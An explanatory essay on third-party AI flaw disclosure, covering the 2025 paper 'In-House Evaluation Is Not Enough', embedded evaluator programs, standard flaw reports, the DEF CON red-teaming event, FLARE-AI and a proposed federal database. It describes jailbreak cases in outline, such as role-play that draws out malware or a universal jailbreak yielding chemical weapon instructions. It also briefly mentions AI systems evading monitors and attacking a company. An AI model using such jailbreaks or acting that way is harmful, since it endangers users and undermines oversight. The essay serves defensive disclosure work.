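# "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough": the 2025 case for third-party AI flaw disclosure

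## What the paper claims, and what it means by a flaw and a third party

In third-party flaw disclosure, people outside an AI company find problems in its systems and report them to those who can fix them. In a typical case from 2023, researchers outside OpenAI found that GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, leaked personal data from its training set, and they worked with OpenAI on a fix before publishing. Some of those researchers later joined a larger group that wanted to set up a regular procedure for such work, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

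*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* appeared in March 2025 and then at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It has 34 authors from 24 organizations. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) lists Shayne Longpre, a PhD student at MIT, and Ruth Appel, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, as co-first authors, and the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang as senior author. The paper covers general-purpose AI systems, which are products, such as chatbots, that run on a model able to do many kinds of tasks.

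Longpre and Appel summarize the paper's proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers should use a standard AI flaw report to describe what they find. Companies should offer safe harbor (a commitment not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith) and flaw bounties (payments for reports). A new Disclosure Coordination Center should pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

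The 24 organizations include universities, AI developers such as Google and Microsoft, and two companies, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, that run bug bounty programs, through which firms pay outsiders to report security holes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. This mix gave the authors practical knowledge that an academic team would have lacked, since bounty platforms sort incoming reports every day and a large developer knows what its engineers need to act on one. Several authors also have a stake in the outcome. Longpre and Appel recommend HackerOne, Bugcrowd and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence as platforms for flaw reports, and all three are among the authors' affiliations. The academics have an interest too, because safe harbor would protect the kind of testing they do. Google and Microsoft would face more outside scrutiny and have fewer legal options under the proposals, so self-interest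 is a less likely explanation for their employees' participation, although an author's affiliation does not commit the employer to anything.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

Much of the paper's case depends on a broad meaning of "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that presents a working reporting system, defines a flaw as anything about a system's condition or behavior that makes it possible to break an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other unwanted effects of its use. It defines an incident as "a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss, or policy violations". Hazard and vulnerability both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second, commonly for threats to software.

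"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. It applies even without malicious intent, and even if no harm has occurred yet. Four examples show how the definitions apply.

| Example | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hole that lets an attacker inject code into a chatbot's software | Flaw and vulnerability | An attacker could use it to cause an incident |
| A jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block | Flaw, and a vulnerability when the concern is an attacker | It violates the company's policy, and someone could use it to do harm |
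| An imaging system that reads scans less accurately for patients of one race | Flaw and hazard | Ordinary use could harm a patient, with no attacker involved |
| A chatbot whose bad mental health advice has already harmed a user | Incident, with a flaw behind it | The harm is a past event, while the behavior that caused it may still be there |

Two of the boundaries are unclear. Since a policy violation alone can count as an incident, a jailbreak that someone has used on a live system to get forbidden instructions is arguably already an incident, even if nobody has acted on the instructions. The phrase "implicit policy" also leaves open who decides what the policy was. Few people would dispute that imaging software should work equally well for all patients, but the phrase could also cover a chatbot's politics or tone.

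The authors had a practical reason to accept this looseness. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) separated conventional software vulnerabilities, such as code injection, from all other AI flaws. Researchers who report conventional vulnerabilities mostly have legal protection, platforms that take their reports, and rewards. In April 2025, they had almost none of this for other flaws, apart from some early bounty programs at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If the paper had covered only vulnerabilities, its proposals would largely have repeated what security researchers already have.

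### Who counts as a third party

Longpre and Appel sort evaluations by how independent the testers are from the company that provides the system. First-party testers are the company's own staff, second-party testers have a contract with the company, and third-party testers have no contractual relationship with it. Longpre's examples of second parties are the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and OpenAI's red-teaming network, a pool of outside experts who try to make its models misbehave. A third party can be any user, journalist, researcher or white-hat hacker (someone who looks for security holes to help close them).

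The UK institute belongs to a government, so Longpre evidently does not think a tester has to be on the company's payroll to count as a second party. Companies often use "third party" more loosely. In a post on external testing, OpenAI uses it for testers who work under the company's confidentiality and publication terms.

Longpre and Appel acknowledge grey areas all along this range, and two arrangements from late 2026 fall into one of them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for several staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot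 veto METR's publication of its findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners.

A report from the following month shows how much a right of redaction can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important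 evidence it could and could not discuss.

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as "embedded assessors". Their terms vary. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides any request for more access. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.

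Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people inside OpenAI for four months and a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

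The depth of this access is also disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

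If the contract is the test, all of these evaluators are second parties, because each works inside a company on terms agreed with it. But the label hides real differences between them. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, and the public can read its conclusions, unlike those of some hired testers. METR has also evaluated models such as DeepSeek-R1 without the developer's involvement, which is third-party evaluation in the strict sense. Because the same organization can be a second party on one job and a third party on another, it makes more sense to apply the label to the evaluation than to the evaluator. The contract still seems a sensible place to draw the line, since it gives the company its say over staff, access and publication.

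### The argument for outside testing

The argument begins with scale. In his talk Longpre estimated that about a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems, in at least tens of languages, and observed that a company's testing team probably does not include a fluent speaker of each. A doctor or a lawyer may also recognize an error that an engineer would miss. The possible flaws range from risks to children who use chatbots as companions to the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The billion is a rough figure, and in the same month Longpre spoke to Stanford HAI of "hundreds of millions", but no internal team could cover that range of languages, expertise and flaws at either number. The estimate does not show how serious the missed flaws are, since a team that tests for the worst dangers first could miss many flaws and still catch most of the grave ones.

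Many flaws also appear only once a system is in use. Longpre and colleagues point to deployment in settings that the developers never considered, which even careful testing before release could not have covered. The GPT-3.5 leak is consistent with this, since outsiders found it in a model that was already public. But it is a single case, and the paper does not compare the number of flaws that surfaced after release with the number that companies caught before. That comparison would require the companies' own records.

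"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" claims that outsiders whom a company contracts to close the gap are less independent than those without a contract. It doesn't compare the two groups' results, and in early 2025 its argument was mostly about incentives. The agreements of late 2026 make the concern more concrete. OpenAI decides which Transluce employees may take part and what they may see, and Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence from public view. This doesn't show that an assessor has softened a conclusion, but readers have to take more of the conclusion on trust.

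The remaining premise concerns the flaws that outsiders already find. Longpre says the finder usually does one of three things: stays silent because they don't know where or how to report the flaw, emails a single company, or posts on social media to avoid losing credit for the discovery. In an article excerpted by MIT Media Lab, he says that some people also keep flaws secret because they fear being banned, or prosecuted for breaking the terms of use. Silence leaves the flaw in place. When a flaw is transferable, meaning it is present in several systems, emailing one company doesn't help the others. A public post can reach attackers before any company has a fix.

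In March 2025 this premise rested largely on the authors' own experience. Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many of the flaw researchers among them did not know about existing reporting channels, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Several times, researchers asked the team where to report a flaw that involved more than one developer. This is decent evidence that even specialists are confused about where to report flaws. It does not show how many flaws go unreported, and it is not fully independent of the original paper, since Longpre led both projects and many of the experts came from institutions whose staff had helped write the paper.

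The main objection is that outsiders can see too little. A member of the public with a chat window, for example, cannot examine a model's training or the controls around it. Longpre grants that in-house teams have deeper access and a lot of expertise, and events since his talk have strengthened the objection. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Tests at that stage could not have caught failures such as the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

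Longpre replies that the three kinds of testing complement each other and that AI companies need all of them. This seems right. Six assessors inside a company may notice that a model is evading its monitors during training, but they are unlikely to notice poor medical advice in a language none of them speaks. The reply leaves open how a company should divide its money and staff between embedded assessors and reports from the public, which someone has to read and check. Transluce, which has now accepted a place inside OpenAI, writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight", and it plans to keep supporting wider access for other researchers.

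## What a standard AI flaw report contains

Someone at the company has to check every report from the public, which is hard when the report is a one-line email complaining of a chatbot's dangerous advice. Longpre and Appel propose a standard form instead, with many fields taken from software security. Some fields fill in automatically on submission, and others are optional. The table uses an invented example to show how a researcher might complete the main fields.

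| Field | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| System and version | Chatbot X, version 4.1, free website, used from Canada |
| Timestamps | Tests ran on May 4, 2026, from 14:00 to 18:00 UTC |
| Description | The chatbot tells users that they can safely combine two medicines that interact dangerously |
| Steps to reproduce | All 200 questions and answers, with a new conversation for each question |
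| Policy violated | The company's promise that the chatbot warns of known drug interactions |
| Priority tags | Physical harm; no attacker needed; no known injury; not yet public |

The system field should identify the model, its version and how the user reached it, since the fault may lie in any of these. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which people use in several versions and modes, through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the team that they need these details. They also want the user's location, because it affects which laws apply.

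Timestamps help a company's staff work out which version of a hosted model was tested, since the company can update the model at any time and users often cannot see which version they have. Several developers also asked for a session identifier, which would let them find the conversation in their logs.

The person sorting the reports uses the description to decide which team should look at the problem. An engineer can follow the reproduction steps to see the failure and later to test whether a fix worked. In the policy field, the reporter explains why the output is a failure, which may not be obvious to someone who thinks the chatbot behaved as intended. Longpre and colleagues changed this field's label from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" after hearing that the original wording sounded as if the reporter was admitting wrongdoing.

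Tags help staff decide what to fix first. The follow-up form has separate questions about severity for individuals and for society, because flattery or subtle misinformation can look minor in one conversation but do serious damage across millions. Companies also want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or soon will, since that changes how quickly they must act.

### Why a software bug report is not enough

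One demonstration is enough to report a typical software bug. An engineer reproduces the attack, fixes the code and runs the attack again. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that this doesn't work for machine learning, because a model makes mistakes even when it works as designed. A report of one email that a spam filter missed is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable.

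A language model may also answer the same prompt differently on each run, so an engineer who gets one good answer has not refuted the report. Once the company changes a hosted model, outsiders can no longer reproduce the failure.

Whether an output is a flaw also depends on what the developer intended. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which came with an extensive model card (a document on a model's purpose, performance and limits), with a model from the French company Mistral meant for other developers to adapt and build into their own systems. The same output could be a flaw in one model and acceptable in the other.

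For flaws in a system's outputs, Longpre and Appel recommend statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. AI Village, the group behind the AI events at the hacking conference DEF CON, explains in its *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* why a single example proves little. If a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs about 100 attempts on average to find a failure. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that some outputs are so unacceptable that one example is enough. A chatbot disclosing a stranger's medical records would presumably be such a case.

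### What 14 failures in 200 prompts show

Suppose that 14 of the 200 answers in the invented report were wrong, which is 7%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure, so the report should include a range. One standard choice is the 95% Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n the number of prompts and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

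With p = 0.07 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 4% to 11%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way from repeated samples would contain the true rate.

The result shows that the failure is not a fluke, but whether it breaks a promise depends on what the company promised. If the company had said that at most 1% of such answers would be wrong, the report would be strong evidence that it broke its promise. If it had said 5%, the report would be inconclusive, because 5% lies inside the interval. The same 7% failure rate from 600 prompts (42 failures) would give an interval of about 5.2% to 9.3%, which just excludes 5%. When the policy is only implicit, there is no stated limit, so someone has to judge whether 7% is too high.

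The interval accounts for chance but not for the choice of prompts. If the tester had tried 2,000 questions and submitted only 200, including all 14 failures, the true failure rate would be 0.7%. If the tester had asked 20 questions ten times each, two bad questions could account for every failure, and the interval would be too narrow. Even without these problems, the prompts may not resemble what patients ask, which would make 7% an unreliable estimate of how many users get a wrong answer.

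A company can also skew results by padding its own tests with easy questions. AI Village warned when it announced its 2024 event that lying with statistics is "possible on both sides". Cattell and colleagues propose letting a company reject a report on statistical grounds, but the reporter could then appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the company's confidential data.

### The rules for researchers

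Researchers would accept rules of engagement in return for fair consideration of their reports. They should do no harm to real users or systems, protect people's privacy, test only what the company has put in scope, and give the company a chance to act before they publish. They would have to follow these rules to receive the legal protection that "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" proposes.

The tester in the invented example could ask all 200 questions without involving any patients. Privacy is harder to protect when the flaw is a leak, because the proof is someone's personal data. The researchers who found the GPT-3.5 leak gave OpenAI 90 days before they published, which Cattell and colleagues describe as standard practice. When the evidence is child sexual abuse material, possessing it may be a crime, so the form from Longpre and colleagues stops such reports and directs people to the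 proper authorities.

The scope rule gives companies the most room to avoid criticism. If a company accepts only reports of security holes, a researcher who tests its medical advice is outside the rules, however careful the work. For this reason, Longpre and Appel ask companies to include safety and trustworthiness. Delaying publication also carries a risk. It keeps attackers from learning about an unfixed security hole, but bad medical advice can harm patients without an attacker, and patients who haven't heard about the problem will go on trusting the answers.

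### The test at DEF CON in 2024

The main field test of this kind of reporting took place in Las Vegas seven months before *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* appeared. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the two-day event, Generative Red Team 2, where 495 participants filed 200 flaw reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo was paired with WildGuard, a second model meant to catch harmful requests and answers. The organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

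The 2023 event was larger. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* counts 2,244 people, who tested models from eight developers. They looked for one-off prompts that drew bad answers. In 2024, participants instead had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, according to CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University.

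Staff from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization, played the part of the company. AI Village's *Rubric* told them to check whether a report showed a violation of the model card, whether published tests already covered the behavior, and whether the evidence was sound, based partly on how much data the participant had and how they had sampled it. A report earned a bounty if it led to a change in the model's documentation, according to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*.

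Most reports failed the first quick check, usually because they gave only one example of a known type of failure. After half a day, the judges raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 bounty for single prompts. They paid more than 20 of the small bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, and then excluded jailbreaks from that tier because participants could mass-produce them. Still, the small payments encouraged some people to continue. One security engineer began with single jailbreaks, learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350.

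Shea-Blymyer, a CSET researcher, won the prize for best single submission. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes asking OLMo to summarize laws that do not exist, such as an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada, and getting confident summaries. The first version of the report had eight prompts. The judges asked for 20, then changed the model card to warn against relying on the model for professional advice. Twenty is a small sample, but it can be enough when a failure is very common. If all 20 prompts had failed, the Wilson interval for the failure rate would have run from about 84% to 100%.

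Participants who disagreed with a decision could appeal to the organizers, who had promised independent experts. Volunteers who took the participants' side did much of the work of settling problems by discussing reports with them and the judges. McGregor and colleagues give no count of appeals, so the event is weak evidence about whether a formal panel would work.

The event exposed several practical problems. Nobody can show that a model violates its stated purpose if its developer has not stated one. The organizers got around this by writing a model card with deliberately unachievable claims, which a commercial developer would be unlikely to do. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* quotes Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, as saying that public red teaming of a model is "not possible" because the documentation is fragmented and the evaluations in it are inadequate.

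Participants also could not see how the parts of the system worked together. During the event, the judges discovered that WildGuard's setup was more permissive than they expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, whereas a stricter setup would have guaranteed a refusal. Many of the reports reflected this setup, but no outsider could have named it in the system field.

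The judges' expertise was also limited. They consulted legal specialists on some reports, and on the second day they accepted only English because they had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. This weakens the argument that outsiders can cover languages a company's own testers do not speak, because even when outsiders find the flaws, the company still needs someone who can read the reports.

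McGregor and colleagues assessed a program that several of them had run, on an open model whose developer wanted criticism. They also admit that the program would have failed if they could not have talked to participants in person. A company that receives reports online would not have that option.

### Low-quality reports

Easier reporting may bring more bad reports. Software companies already have this problem. GitHub, which hosts software projects, said that reports showing no real security impact had increased sharply, while legitimate ones had also grown. It said that AI tools had made it easier to start doing security research and that some other companies had closed their bounty programs. GitHub still welcomed AI-assisted work but began to require a working proof of concept, which demonstrates that the attack succeeds.

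In July, GitHub (2026) tightened its program again by limiting researchers without a track record to at most four initial reports, explicitly to reduce "low-effort and AI-generated reports", and reserving its best rewards for an invitation-only group. *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that payouts for everyone else fell by at least half at every severity level. In October, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) described similar complaints about poorly researched AI-generated reports.

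GitHub evidently did not think that demanding proof was enough, although it published no figures on how well the demand had worked. Statistical evidence would probably be even less effective at screening out bad reports. A company can test a software exploit by running it, but an AI agent can produce 200 prompts, 200 answers and a confidence interval in minutes, or make them up. Requiring such evidence therefore helps only if the company can check it easily. The DEF CON platform recorded every prompt and output, so participants could not hide the cases in which the model behaved well, and Cattell and colleagues want software to rerun submitted examples automatically. Rerunning them would catch invented results, but in the drug example a pharmacist might still have to read the answers.

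Honest users would find the requirement harder to meet. A patient who gets one dangerous answer won't write 199 more questions, and even Shea-Blymyer's first eight prompts fell short. Longpre and colleagues heard from reporters who wanted a short form and companies that wanted detail. Their form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Statistics are optional, which seems better than requiring them. Reports can be prioritized and paid for based on their evidence, and the company can treat a bare report as a lead and test it much more easily than the patient could.

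Reports with little detail are also the easiest to mass-produce, so a company would need some other defense against a flood of them. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system like the one GitHub now uses. Such a system fits poorly with the anonymous reporting that Longpre and Appel want, although a pseudonymous account could build a record without revealing a name. Security researchers also suggested software that groups near-identical reports, so that staff would not have to read 50 small variations on one jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research the question of how their form affects the number of reports and the time it takes to sort them.

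## Getting one report to every company affected

After one company has checked and accepted a report, others may need to fix the same flaw. Longpre and Appel write that flaws often transfer between similar systems. One reason is that many products run on the same model. For example, a flaw in Claude may also appear in Cursor, a coding tool that offers the model. Separately developed models can also share weaknesses, presumably because their developers use similar data and training methods. Longpre and colleagues cite *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, as evidence that one attack can work on many systems.

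A flaw in one model does not always affect others. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe tests of four leading models with simple, publicly known techniques. The testers looked at universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, and found tens to hundreds of them, but in only two of the four models. A jailbreak that works on one model is therefore a reason to test the others, but it doesn't prove they are vulnerable.

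Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so the other companies stay exposed unless the researcher tells them. A confidentiality agreement with the first company may forbid that. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that telling a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. The researcher also may not know whom to tell, because companies often build a model into a product without announcing it.

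### How the proposed center would handle a jailbreak

Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center to get one report to every company affected. In a hypothetical example of how it might work, a researcher finds that a certain kind of role-play gets models from companies A and B to write working malware. A start-up has built a coding assistant on A's model. B publishes its model's weights, which anyone can download from a hosting site. The researcher has not tested company C's model.

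The researcher sends the center one report. Its staff check that the jailbreak works and decide how urgent it is. They would have good reason to try it on other models too, and in this case they find that C's model is also vulnerable.

The next step is to route the report. Longpre and Appel list the possible recipients as data providers, system developers, model hubs and hosts, app developers, distribution platforms and government agencies. In this case, the three developers need the full prompts to reproduce the failure. The start-up needs enough detail to run its own filter until A has a fix, and the hosting site could warn people who download B's model.

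The center also sets an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it from the public. Suppose it lasts 60 days. A and C block the jailbreak within three weeks, but B asks for another month. If the center refuses, it publishes a working attack on B's model. If it agrees, the researcher waits longer for credit, users stay uninformed, and attackers have another month to find the same trick. Longpre and Appel want the center to help settle such requests. But with a transferable flaw, no date will suit everyone, because the slowest company's delay affects all the others.

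When the embargo ends, the center tells the public about the flaw. It might describe the method in general terms and leave out the prompts, because some systems will still be vulnerable. For example, B can release a corrected model but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### What CERT/CC does for software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for software since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that it takes vulnerability reports, arranges fixes with the affected companies under an embargo, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. CERT/CC cannot order companies to fix anything, but they cannot keep a finding secret indefinitely, and the prospect of publication gives them a reason to act.

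CERT/CC staff look for affected companies beyond the one the reporter had in mind. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, says that reporters who spot a problem in one system are "not looking across all the vendors" to see who shares it. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC can issue a CVE ID, a standard identifier that lets companies and users know they mean the same vulnerability.

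Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure greatly sped up companies' release of software patches. But it is harder to tell when an AI flaw is fixed. A software company can usually name the version that removes a bug, whereas a jailbreak that worked in 60 of 100 attempts might still work in five after an update. Someone would have to decide whether that reduction is enough to end the embargo.

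CERT/CC already accepts AI vulnerabilities, so the imagined jailbreak may not require a new center. But CERT/CC's form covers only vulnerabilities, so it would not suit a report on an imaging system that reads scans less accurately for patients of one race. Few AI researchers know about CERT/CC. Longpre and colleagues want AI flaw reporting to make more use of such bodies, and extending one that companies already trust seems easier than starting from nothing. The extended body would need people who can judge medical advice or bias as well as security.

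### FLARE-AI

In 2025, Stanford HAI reported that the team was talking to partners about piloting the center. On July 1, 2026, the group released FLARE-AI, a more modest project. The open-source website helps people write a report and choose who should receive it.

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 prominent reporting systems. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organizations. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The table compares five of these systems with FLARE-AI.

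| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
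| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The figure of eight systems that coordinate overstates how much coordination happens, because it includes any system with a process for sharing reports, whether or not anyone uses it. The eight include forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The team reviewed most of the forms in mid-2025, so some may have changed since.

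FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. The imagined jailbreak would presumably count as a vulnerability, because an attacker could use it but it has harmed nobody yet. The researcher would therefore see questions about attackers that someone reporting bad medical advice would not.

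Answering yes to the third question ends the process. Only one of the 12 surveyed systems, the AI Incident Database, offered guidance on such cases. Child-safety experts had suggested a second route, sending the evidence to the authorities and a report without the illegal material to FLARE-AI. Blocking the whole report is legally safer, but the developer then won't learn of the problem through FLARE-AI.

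For everything else, the result is a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it. If the report names A's model, FLARE-AI can suggest A, CERT/CC and the relevant databases as recipients. The researcher chooses among them, and software can convert the report into each recipient's format. But the suggestions depend on what the researcher enters. Someone who has tested only A's model would not be prompted to tell C, so C would learn of the flaw only if a recipient such as CERT/CC checked whether other companies were affected.

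The tool was a demo at launch and delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. CERT/CC is one of the recipients, and its experts review FLARE-AI reports and arrange disclosure with other companies when they think it is warranted. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to take part.

Security researchers tested prototypes of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, which helped the team clarify confusing terms and add missing options. Nobody has shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also does less than the proposed center would, because it can record a researcher's planned publication date but cannot negotiate a common date with A, B and C.

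### A federal database

Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer want the government to build part of this system. On June 18, they introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9333, which would create a voluntary reporting program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. They modeled the program on the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs for software, according to *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security* (Office of Rep. Deborah Ross).

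NIST would set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one, and it could give the work to a university or research institution. It would also bring together companies, academics and civil society groups to agree on definitions, ways to rank flaws, and norms for when to publish them. A report to Congress would follow within three years.

*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (House Science Committee, 2026) defines a flaw in almost the same words as the researchers do, and neither definition requires malicious intent or harm. The sponsors' announcement does not mention the researchers, but the wording strongly suggests that whoever drafted the bill had read their work. An earlier bill from Ross dealt with vulnerabilities and incidents rather than flaws, according to *Passed Out of House Science Committee* (Office of Rep. Deborah Ross).

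The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to send H.R. 9333 to the full House. That is a good sign for the idea, but the earlier bill also cleared the committee and never became law. If H.R. 9333 doesn't pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would need to reintroduce it.

If the bill passed, it would create a database where people could look up flaws. It would not create the center that Longpre and Appel describe, which would contact the companies affected by a flaw. Nor would it require a company to accept a report, warn a competitor or fix anything.

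The White House has its own clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers, whereas H.R. 9333 concerns flaws in AI systems themselves. Hale (2026), in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported in July that Gold Eagle would help organizations share and patch such software flaws. A month later, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts were calling the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown, although they thought it could help organizations decide what to patch first.

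### Attackers, rivals and disputed flaws

A center that held details of many unfixed jailbreaks would be an obvious target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. A researcher can write and download a report without leaving a copy on the server, then decide whom to send it to.

This answer protects the website better than the information, because sending a report to 12 organizations creates 12 places from which someone could steal it. The technical design also lets recipients retrieve reports and export them in bulk, which would seem to require storing them somewhere. A full Disclosure Coordination Center could not give the same answer, because its staff would need the report throughout the embargo. It could still limit what each recipient sees, as FLARE-AI's design does by giving developers the full technical details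 and incident databases only what is public.

Competition between companies would hinder a center less than it hinders direct sharing. C now learns about the jailbreak only if the researcher, A or B chooses to tell it, whereas a center would notify C. The largest developers can also share such information under an agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. The start-up in the example would still depend on A for a warning.

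Delivering a report does not mean that anyone will act on it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A center with a publication deadline would have more leverage than a single researcher, though it would have less leverage over a company that doesn't mind the publicity than over one that does.

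The hardest problem may be deciding what counts as a flaw, and Longpre and colleagues concede that others may dispute their view. This hardly matters for the malware jailbreak, because all three companies would presumably forbid the output. But a report could concern blunt political opinions, which A considers a flaw and B considers a feature. The center could send that report to both companies without taking sides, but it would be siding with A if it published the report as an unfixed flaw in B's product.

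Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that a clearinghouse grade jailbreaks against a common standard, written with input from all the leading developers, because companies have a reason to play down reports about their own products. Anthropic has already worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Agreeing on a scale for flattery or political bias will be much harder, so a clearinghouse would do well to begin with dangers that every company already recognizes.

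### How long to keep a flaw secret

The broad definition of a flaw also complicates the timing of disclosure, since secrecy helps with some flaws and does harm with others. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, addresses this by dividing flaws into two groups.

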